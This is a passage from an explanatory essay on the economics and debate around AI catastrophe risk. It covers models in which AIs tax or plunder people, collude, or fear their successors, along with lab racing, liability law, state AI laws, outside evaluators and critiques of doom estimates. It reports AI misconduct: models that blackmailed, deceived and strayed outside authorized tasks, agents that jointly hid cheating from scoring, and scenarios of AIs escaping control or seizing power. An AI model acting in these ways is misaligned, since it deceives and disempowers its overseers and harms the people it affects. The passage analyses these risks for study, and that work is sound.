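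An AI could also spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep secrets, and would attach duties to the rights they grant. For example, AIs might have to report how they use their computing power, and the law might forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. The penalty for a breach would depend on how far the breach helped the AI escape control, since it would often do no immediate harm. Fines could deter an AI that owns property, but only while people were able to collect them.

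Salib and Goldstein argue that rights are still worth the risk, because without them a moderately powerful AI would almost certainly attack. This follows from the numbers in their first table, though they acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If people could have kept the AI under control without granting it rights, granting them might create a new danger.

### Can either side trust a deal?

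Suppose a company promises an AI computing time next year if it admits now that its goals differ from the company's. The admission would help the company find the fault in the AI's training. Under current law, however, the AI can't enforce the promise, and its owner can take back whatever it receives. The company could instead pay a human trustee, who could sue on the AI's behalf, but the AI would then have to trust the trustee.

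The AI would also have to believe that the offer was real. Developers routinely test AIs in fictional situations, and Chen and colleagues' testing scheme depends on erasing an AI's memory and making tests look like real work. These methods help people find out what an AI will do, but they also give it reason to doubt any promise it receives. A company that wanted to make deals might need a channel that it never used for tests, and a record of kept promises that the AI could check.

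An expected shift in power can also lead to war, a problem Salib and Goldstein call a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of defeating an AI today but will have only a 20 percent chance in five years, and that a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units of resources at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 to people. In five years, fighting will be worth 64 to the AI, so it will accept nothing less, and people can keep at most 36. People therefore do better to attack now, unless the AI can make a binding commitment to leave them more later. The AI can foresee this, so it may attack first.

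Salib and Goldstein think gains from trade can solve this problem. In the example, future trade worth another 30 to people would raise the value of peace to 66, just enough to make them wait. But this works only if people expect to keep those gains when the AI is stronger, and a contract can't guarantee that if the AI no longer needs courts.

### Thompson's rational autocrat

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks what would happen if an AI were too powerful for any court to restrain. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. He then removes people's defenses one at a time.

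| People's position | What restrains the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft at a reasonable cost | Fear of punishment | It trades |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory | Loss of future income | It takes a limited share |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | Its stake in what they will produce later | It taxes them |
| It has only one chance to take anything | They produce very little unless it pays in advance | It trades on credit |

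Each of the last three results requires a patient AI. Suppose a ruling AI can take everything people have this year, which is worth S, but they then produce so little that it gets only s in each later year. It could instead tax them and get T every year. It prefers taxation if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

where δ is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, it taxes people as long as δ is at least 67 percent. At 90 percent, taxing them forever is worth 400 and robbing them is worth 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a program with backups has no natural lifespan. He also warns that developers who make AIs short-sighted to keep them from seeking power may make them more predatory.

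The same inequality applies when people can flee to a rival, with s as the income left after they move. Their threat to leave works only if the rival would take less from them than the local AI. A rival might take less because it needed less zinc, for example.

In the last row of the table, people can't be sure of ever seeing the AI again, so they make only enough zinc for themselves. An AI that wants more has to pay first. Thompson takes this from a study of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. The AI pays if later delivery is worth at least as much to it now as its next-best project. If the zinc is worth 10 to it on delivery and the project is worth 8 now, it must value a later delivery at 80 percent or more of an immediate one. But Thompson's game ends at delivery, so the AI has no chance to take its payment back, as a bandit might if he met the same villagers on the way home.

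All of this depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Suppose it can build machines that mine zinc without people, and would earn 60 a year from the land after getting rid of the people there. With s at 60 and T at 40, robbery earns the AI more in the first year and every year after. Patience no longer protects people, because a patient AI has more reason to invest in replacing them. Thompson argues that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to do less damage, as a town might pay a factory to pollute less. But if the AI doesn't need anything people have, it is hard to see what they could offer it.

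Thompson uses "catastrophe" to mean something close to total plunder. He accepts that an AI might enslave people, but argues that a patient owner would feed them, treat their illnesses and educate them to keep them productive. Humanity would survive, but permanent enslavement would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Thompson's model is therefore a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a permanent loss of control.

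### Rivals, cartels and natural selection

People can play AIs off against one another only if the AIs don't cooperate. Thompson notes that if the AIs collude, people lose the option of leaving and are back under a single ruler. Cartels often collapse because each member gains by cheating, but patient members can sustain them.

Suppose two AIs could take 50 a year each by agreeing not to attract each other's subjects, or 20 each by competing. An AI that broke the agreement would take nearly 100 for one year, while people moved to its territory, and 20 a year after that. It does better to keep the agreement if δ is above 62.5 percent. Patience makes a single ruler gentler in Thompson's model, but it also makes this cartel more stable. People could offer a bonus to the first AI that broke the agreement, but at a δ of 90 percent the bonus would have to exceed 220, which is more than the two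 AIs together take in two years under the agreement.

AIs may also collude more easily than companies do. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies of one AI, if they have identical goals and can coordinate, are best thought of as a single decision-maker. Using AIs from different developers and limiting how they communicate should make collusion harder, but neither would stop systems that could predict each other's actions.

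Competition can be dangerous even without collusion. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study an economy in which firms use AI to produce goods, including more AI. Machines that divert production toward making more machines can displace those that serve consumers, because they multiply faster. Suppose 1 percent of machines secretly use some of their output to increase their own number by 5 percent a year, while the number of other machines stays the same. After a century, they make up 57 percent of all machines.

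If firms could see perfectly what their machines were doing, they could refuse to buy the self-promoting ones. Ely and Szentes find that without perfect transparency, the only stable competitive outcome reduces consumption to catastrophic levels. The rivals Thompson describes compete for productive people, which gives them a reason to treat people well. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines compete to multiply, and people may lose even though no single AI ever rules them. Thompson's model fits better if AIs still gain more from attracting people than from making more AIs.

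### An AI that fears its own successor

A superintelligence might hold back even if it did not need people. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) starts with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip AI begins as the weakest and can use resources to become stronger. If overpowering the next person takes 5 units of resources and that person owns 8, the AI gains 3. If every such step gains more than it uses, the AI becomes stronger than everyone and takes everything.

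Gans then assumes that an AI can't make itself more powerful directly and has to build a specialist AI whose goal is to gain power. The specialist would be stronger than its maker, have a different goal and want its maker's resources. The paperclip AI would therefore face the same control problem people faced when they built it, and would do better not to switch the specialist on.

This argument doesn't depend on the AI needing human workers, consent or courts, only on its being unable to control what it builds. But a superintelligence might be much better than people at controlling what it builds. It might also avoid a conflict of interest by building a stronger version of itself with the same goal.

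The AI also doesn't have to be certain that its successor will be loyal. In the jungle, a stronger AI with other goals always takes everything, so a disloyal successor would leave the first AI with no paperclips. But suppose a paperclip AI expects to make a million paperclips if it builds no successor, and a billion if it builds a stronger AI that turns out to be loyal. Building the successor then raises the expected number of paperclips as long as the chance of loyalty is above one in a thousand. An AI that expects people to switch it off soon has even less to lose.

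Gans concedes in VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* that Bostrom's catastrophe might follow if AIs could improve themselves directly, or were fully confident of controlling their successors. Gans thinks the greater risk is that a person will deliberately build an AI to gain power, and that it will succeed. A paperclip AI's reluctance to build successors it might not control would not stop that person. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, likewise argues that AIs have reason not to improve themselves, but warns that an AI could still hack, deceive people or control weapons without becoming more intelligent.

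## Do the companies building AI have reason to build it safely?

The people who build AI respond to incentives too. In Bostrom's account, the sponsor of an AI project has to worry that its engineers will serve their own interests, and the public has a similar worry about AI companies. A company that releases a powerful system early keeps the profit, but if the system causes a disaster, other people bear most of the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason companies may invest too little in safety.

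Suppose an early release would earn a company $100 billion but add a 1 percent chance of a disaster. The disaster would destroy the company, which is worth $1 trillion, and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The company's expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so its expected net gain is $90 billion. Everyone else's expected loss is $1 trillion. The company's managers presumably also want to stay alive, but a race can lead even people who fear a disaster to risk causing one.

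### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. In the model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

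Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and the extra risk in those cases costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

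s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A high μ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formula gives a safety level of 1, so there is no risk of disaster. If each team learns its own capability, however, in equilibrium it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A team with a capability of 2 still takes every precaution, but one with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, because it will probably lose unless it takes risks. The average risk of disaster rises to 33 percent.

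If each team knows the other's capability as well as its own, the risk rises to 42 percent. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it is willing to drop almost all its precautions. The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

| Risk of disaster when μ is 2 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
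|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they are ignorant, because none knows that it is behind or that a rival is close. Teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with full knowledge and 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability.

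Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weaker teams gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind. But the finding about information depends on each team choosing its safety level once, without being able to react to what the others do.

### When rivals can respond to each other

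In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rivals soon agreed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

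Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and the risk of disaster is the same no matter how far the firms get ahead of that research. If the risk is below 5 percent a year, restraint can't last, because either firm gains by racing. If it is above 10 percent, a firm does better to slow down at times even if its rival always races, and both firms can settle at the pace of safety research. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

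Information makes restraint easier here, because a firm that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and this threat discourages both from trying. But firms can hide new models for a while. In the example, if firms discount future profits by 15 percent a year and the risk is 5.5 percent, restraint lasts only if rivals discover hidden models within about a year.

Information about rivals is therefore dangerous when teams make one final choice, but useful when they can respond to each other. AI companies release new systems every few months, so the later model, in which teams can respond, probably describes them better, at least until one company is close to a system that would end the race.

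Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what would persuade a racing company to wait another month. The delay has to reduce the hazard (the risk of catastrophe, added up over time) by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning. With three companies, r at 0.25 percent, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, the required reduction is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. If a rule bound all three companies, a reduction of only 0.25 percent would justify the delay, because the companies would take the whole hazard into account and none would lose its place by waiting.

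In Gan's main scenario, the race has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the best rule for all companies lowers this to 6 percent by extending development from 18 months to 69. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a forecasting group. If the starting chance is only 25 percent, the rule lowers it to about 4 percent. If one company alone slows as much as the rule would require, its rivals keep most of their speed, and the chance falls only from 75 to 57 percent.

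### Liability and insurance

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it does to others. If a company would have to pay for a $2 billion accident, it has reason to spend up to $20 million to remove a 1 percent chance of one. That spending may also help prevent larger disasters if the same faults cause both.

Damages can't deter the company risking the $100 trillion disaster. It already stands to lose everything it owns, so a court could take nothing more, and releasing early still leaves it $90 billion ahead. If the disaster killed everyone, there would be no court and nobody to compensate.

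An advantage of insurance is that the company pays before the disaster. An insurer able to cover the full $100 trillion would charge at least $1 trillion for a 1 percent risk, and the company would wait. But no insurer has that much money. If it could cover at most $2 trillion, a fair premium would be $20 billion, and the company would still go ahead.

An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that developers could jointly own an insurer and police each other through it. Suppose five companies worth $1 trillion each pledged everything they had. The early release would then cost the other four an expected $40 billion, so they would have good reason to inspect the system and charge the first company for the risk. But the first company would still be $50 billion ahead after paying them $40 billion. Joint insurance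 would therefore work better for disasters whose damage the companies could cover together.

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers that publish safety plans from liability for critical harms, unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. Because carelessness alone would not make them liable for such harms, these developers would have less reason to prevent accidents, even ones they could pay for.

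### What the state laws change

California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the first law of its kind in the United States, is mainly about disclosure. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if one incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

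New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*) and higher fines for repeat violations (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify as its main step beyond the other two laws (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, gives the Illinois law's fines and dates, and Particle News gives its reporting deadline.

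| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

The fines hardly affect a developer's payoff. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. If such a company could earn an extra $100 million by breaking its plan, a $3 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still shows an earlier version of New York's law, which allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

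Developers also write the plans they must follow, so a company that makes strict promises is more likely to break one than a company that makes vague ones. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois's audits check whether companies meet their own standards. The audits make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise, but they don't make the promises stricter. The developer also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

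Disclosure can still affect payoffs indirectly if customers, investors or legislators react to what they learn from the published plans and safety reports. But California and New York keep individual incident reports out of public records, and their yearly summaries will not name the companies, so customers can't use incident reports to avoid a developer with a bad record.

### Evaluators, staff and a shelved model

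AI companies have also voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations, which publish independently but may face redactions and requests for delay.

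These evaluators can reveal information but cannot stop a release. A company could lose customers or face regulation after a bad report, so evaluation may encourage some care. It could also support the kind of restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe, if evaluators could tell each company that its rivals were not secretly racing ahead.

Employees know things that outsiders don't. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing such risks if they warn California's attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger, but not if they warn reporters.

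In September 2026 OpenAI gave up a planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

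OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company in a race will sometimes accept a delay. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an assistant that deceives them. The decision gives little evidence of what a company would do in the harder case, where customers like a model that puts other people at risk.

### Licenses and agreements to slow down

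A licensing law would forbid a company from releasing a model until a regulator approved it. This would change the company's payoff much more than the current fines do. If a model would earn $500 million a month, a two-month delay after a failed test would cost the company $1 billion, more than 300 times the largest fine in the three state laws.

A licensing requirement for releasing models would not cover models that a company used only internally. It might encourage companies to keep their most dangerous models for themselves, an option that Axios says staff are already debating. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, but they don't need permission to use the models.

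An agreement among all the leading companies would remove the fear of losing to a rival that didn't slow down. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

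Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Its audits might lead companies to do more safety research, but that would also make racing less dangerous and so more attractive. In Gan's main scenario, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of every company's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. Also adding a common rule on speed lowers it to about 4 percent.

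AI companies that agree to limit how fast they develop AI may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements among competitors to hold back products because they usually hurt customers. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. The threat of damages gives companies a reason not to coordinate on safety. Gan suggests that the law could distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

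An American agreement would also leave out Chinese developers. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president opposes cooperating with them on safety. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries as well as to firms. If so, each country could have reason to hold back without a treaty, provided the danger was great enough and each could see fairly quickly what the other was building.

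## What do critics say against the prediction of doom?

Many critics accept that a superintelligence with a bad goal could destroy humanity, but deny that this is likely. In his April 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, split the argument for such a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the estimates to get the overall probability of catastrophe.

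### Multiplying the premises

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate, 2021 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
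| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Someone who finds every one of the six 80 percent likely should put the conclusion at only 26 percent.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's entire future. The passage of time explains part of such a rise. Companies already sell AI agents that plan, and they compete hard to build better ones, so his first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100 percent and leaving the other four unchanged gives an estimate of about 10 percent.

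He never put much weight on the exact figure. His estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and using low and high values for each premise gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent.

Yudkowsky thinks that estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages misleads people, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms, a researcher at the institute Yudkowsky founded, explains it in a reply to a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had put the risk at 2.6 percent. The blogger gave a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, 70 percent that ordinary training makes it safe, 70 percent that other methods work if training doesn't, 60 percent that people catch a dangerous system and shut it down, and 20 percent that the system couldn't win anyway. Multiplying the chances that each of these five safeguards fails, 0.9 × 0.3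 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, gives the 2.6 percent.

One part of the fallacy is failing to update the chance of a later failure on the assumption that an earlier one has happened. Suppose alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend) is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, there is a 95 percent chance that a company releases a dangerous system and a 95 percent chance that people fail to contain it. If it is easy, both chances are 25 percent. Each failure then has a 60 percent chance overall, and multiplying these gives a 36 percent chance of both. But a dangerous release would be evidence that alignment is hard, which would raise the chance of failed containment to about 80 percent, so the correct chance of both failures is 48 percent.

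People tend to give middling probabilities to any claim put in front of them, so an argument's combined probability depends on how many premises it is divided into. If each premise gets 80 percent, three premises give 51 percent and twelve give 7 percent. Harms shows that dividing the question can also make doom look more likely. Someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years has accepted, perhaps without noticing, a 63 percent chance of extinction over the century.

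Carlsmith knew of these problems. He rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, which makes his total a lower bound. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did take the earlier failures into account, and that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Multiplication helps two people find which premise they disagree about, but it is a poor way to settle the total.

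Despite his optimism, he calls a 2.6 percent risk insane. He thinks it makes a reader more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car accident, and he wants the world to do much more about it.

### What experts estimate

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports these results beside those from the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean was 50.5 percent before anyone spoke. People who choose to attend an event on extinction are not a fair sample, and Carlsmith acknowledges the same problem with his own friends and colleagues.

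More recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The slow scenario assumes that AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. AI systems that prove new theorems are arguably already beyond that, so 10 percent is probably the better guide. Neither figure is an estimate of existential risk, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, or could lose control of its future without anyone dying.

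Some people inside AI companies are far more worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their statements. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

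O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think survey designers should stop asking researchers for the probability of doom, because a single number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In June and July 2024, they asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent of answers concerned existential risk, while about 11 percent concerned malicious use and 9 percent misinformation.

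This shows that extinction did not dominate researchers' thinking in 2024, but it is weak evidence of how likely they considered it. A researcher could worry more about other risks and still believe there is a 5 percent chance of extinction.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. But the models learned from what people have written on the subject, so their answers reflect the human debate more than they offer a separate opinion.

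### Counting bad goals

Some people argue for a high probability of doom by counting possible goals. They reason that very many goals would lead an AI to behave well in training and only a few of them are good for people, so a trained AI will probably have a bad one.

The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has learned to label its training pictures as cats or dogs and now sees 20 new ones. There are 1,048,576 ways to label them, all consistent with its perfect record in training, and only one is entirely correct. Counting the possibilities would therefore put the chance of a perfect score below one in a million. Good networks often get perfect scores on 20 pictures, because training strongly favors regular patterns over arbitrary ones rather than picking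 at random from everything that fits.

This is a strong objection, related to Thorstad's complaint about counting states. It defeats any attempt to infer a probability directly from the number of possible goals, but it doesn't show that training favors the goals developers want. "Help people" is a regular pattern, but so is "produce whatever the people scoring the answers approve of", and the two fit the training record about equally well. The game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin also learned a simple, regular pattern. Anyone who stops counting goals has to look at how training works and what trained systems do, and that evidence is mixed.

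### The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains almost none of that evidence. They published the essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, and they write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange preferences nobody intended, as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream, and that a superintelligence would kill everyone as a side effect of satisfying them. According to Barnett and colleagues, the book supports this mainly with parables and fiction, and one of its three parts is a story about an invented AI called Sable.

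The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists real cases, including a Claude model that blackmailed an executive, a chatbot that became extremely sycophantic, and another that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say this is how one would expect a mind with alien drives to behave. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are thoroughly human, so the cases suggest that AI systems resemble the people whose writing they learned from.

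Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training an AI and evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train a network, slightly adjusts all the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. They think this is more like raising a child, and that a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

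Critics also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the good behavior of current models by arguing that many different goals could lead a model to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

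The cookie example is weaker than it looks. We trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, and because nobody spent months adjusting her brain to make her hand out cookies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers trained the models until they seemed friendly, so their seeming friendly is poor evidence of anything else. Harms adds that if slaveholders had trained an AI by scoring its answers, it would have learned to argue for slavery.

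One reader of the essay observed that a single human who became superintelligent could be disastrous just by being selfish, so the danger does not depend on alien preferences either.

The charge that the theory can't be tested is harder to answer. If a model's blackmail counts as evidence for the theory, a model's refusal to blackmail must count against it, at least a little. Suppose a test is equally likely to go well or badly, and a bad result would raise someone's estimate of the danger from 50 to 60 percent. A good result must then lower it to 40. People who raise their estimate after every failure but don't lower it after any success will end up nearly certain of doom whatever happens. They can consistently call friendly behavior *weak* evidence of safety, but a large amount of weak evidence should still make someone who is 95 percent sure of doom less sure.

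Harms partly concedes this. He says the book is a short introduction for the general public, and that its authors are confident because they spent years looking for a solution and failed to find one. In his view, a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as they are has made a mistake. This defense is reasonable, but readers still can't check the experience behind the authors' near-certainty.

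### Patching faults as they appear

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people will get only one try, because engineers can test and correct an AI only before it is strong enough to kill everyone, and any mistake after that is fatal. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power between powerless and all-powerful. For example, nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, yet it can't conquer the world. They argue that if AI systems pass through these levels gradually, people will see problems and fix them.

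The economics blogger Nicholas Decker develops this idea in a 2026 post, *AI Alignment is the Default*, which criticizes AI 2040, a proposal to pause at a high level of capability and do alignment research. He points out that aviation became safe without a grand theory of why airplanes crash. If metal fatigue brings down an airplane, regulators order inspections, and engineers also test in advance and build in spare parts. Nobody works on the safety of flying saucers, he argues, and if someone invents them, engineers will make them safe in the same way. He recalls that people who worried about AI in the 2000s imagined a hand-written program and did not foresee machine learning. He sees no deep difference between training a system to write working code and training it not to kill people, and he expects AIs to help by monitoring one another. He fears instead that people will use obedient AI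 to do terrible things.

Scott Alexander answered on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by asking whether this plan would work on Decker himself. In his story, Decker falls into Hell, where huge, slow-witted demons make him do clerical work and beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape. He soon stops doing either. The roughly ten thousand demons then decide to clone him and his friends to make ten million human slaves, all with superhuman strength. When he asks whether they fear a revolt, they say that beating has fixed every problem so far and will fix future ones too.

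Alexander observes that airplanes don't behave well in the wind tunnel in order to crash later. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests, however, worked together to hide their cheating from the scoring system. A child punished for stealing may learn that stealing is wrong or may just learn not to get caught, and developers can't yet tell which kind of lesson a model has learned.

The story assumes that Decker already wants to be free when he arrives in Hell, while an AI gets whatever wants it has from its training. A system that only ever wanted to do clerical work would not revolt, however powerful it was. Alexander's argument therefore shows only that punishing visible faults is not enough to tell us whether AI will rebel, and he himself places AI somewhere between airplanes and people. He also mentions research suggesting that cheating learned in one kind of training often doesn't spread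 to other situations, which favors Decker's side.

Patching also requires that people survive the faults. Suppose each of ten successive designs has a 10 percent chance of a disastrous flaw that testing misses. In aviation, this means about one terrible crash, followed by a better airplane. If people would not survive the first disaster, their chance of getting through all ten designs is only 35 percent. Decker is probably right about faults that appear early and do limited harm, and most faults may be of this kind, but his comparison gives no reason to expect that all of them will be.

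The reason AI systems have done so little damage so far also matters. METR, which caught models cheating on its tests, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk from its own models. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic's next report, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarizes, treated misalignment as a separate threat and rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low.

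METR reviewed that claim in October 2026, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training, and it was not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. If METR is correct, successful patching explains less of the good record than Decker's comparison suggests. METR's judgment also covers models as they stood in July 2026, and limited capabilities become a weaker reason as models become more capable.

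### Is AI a normal technology?

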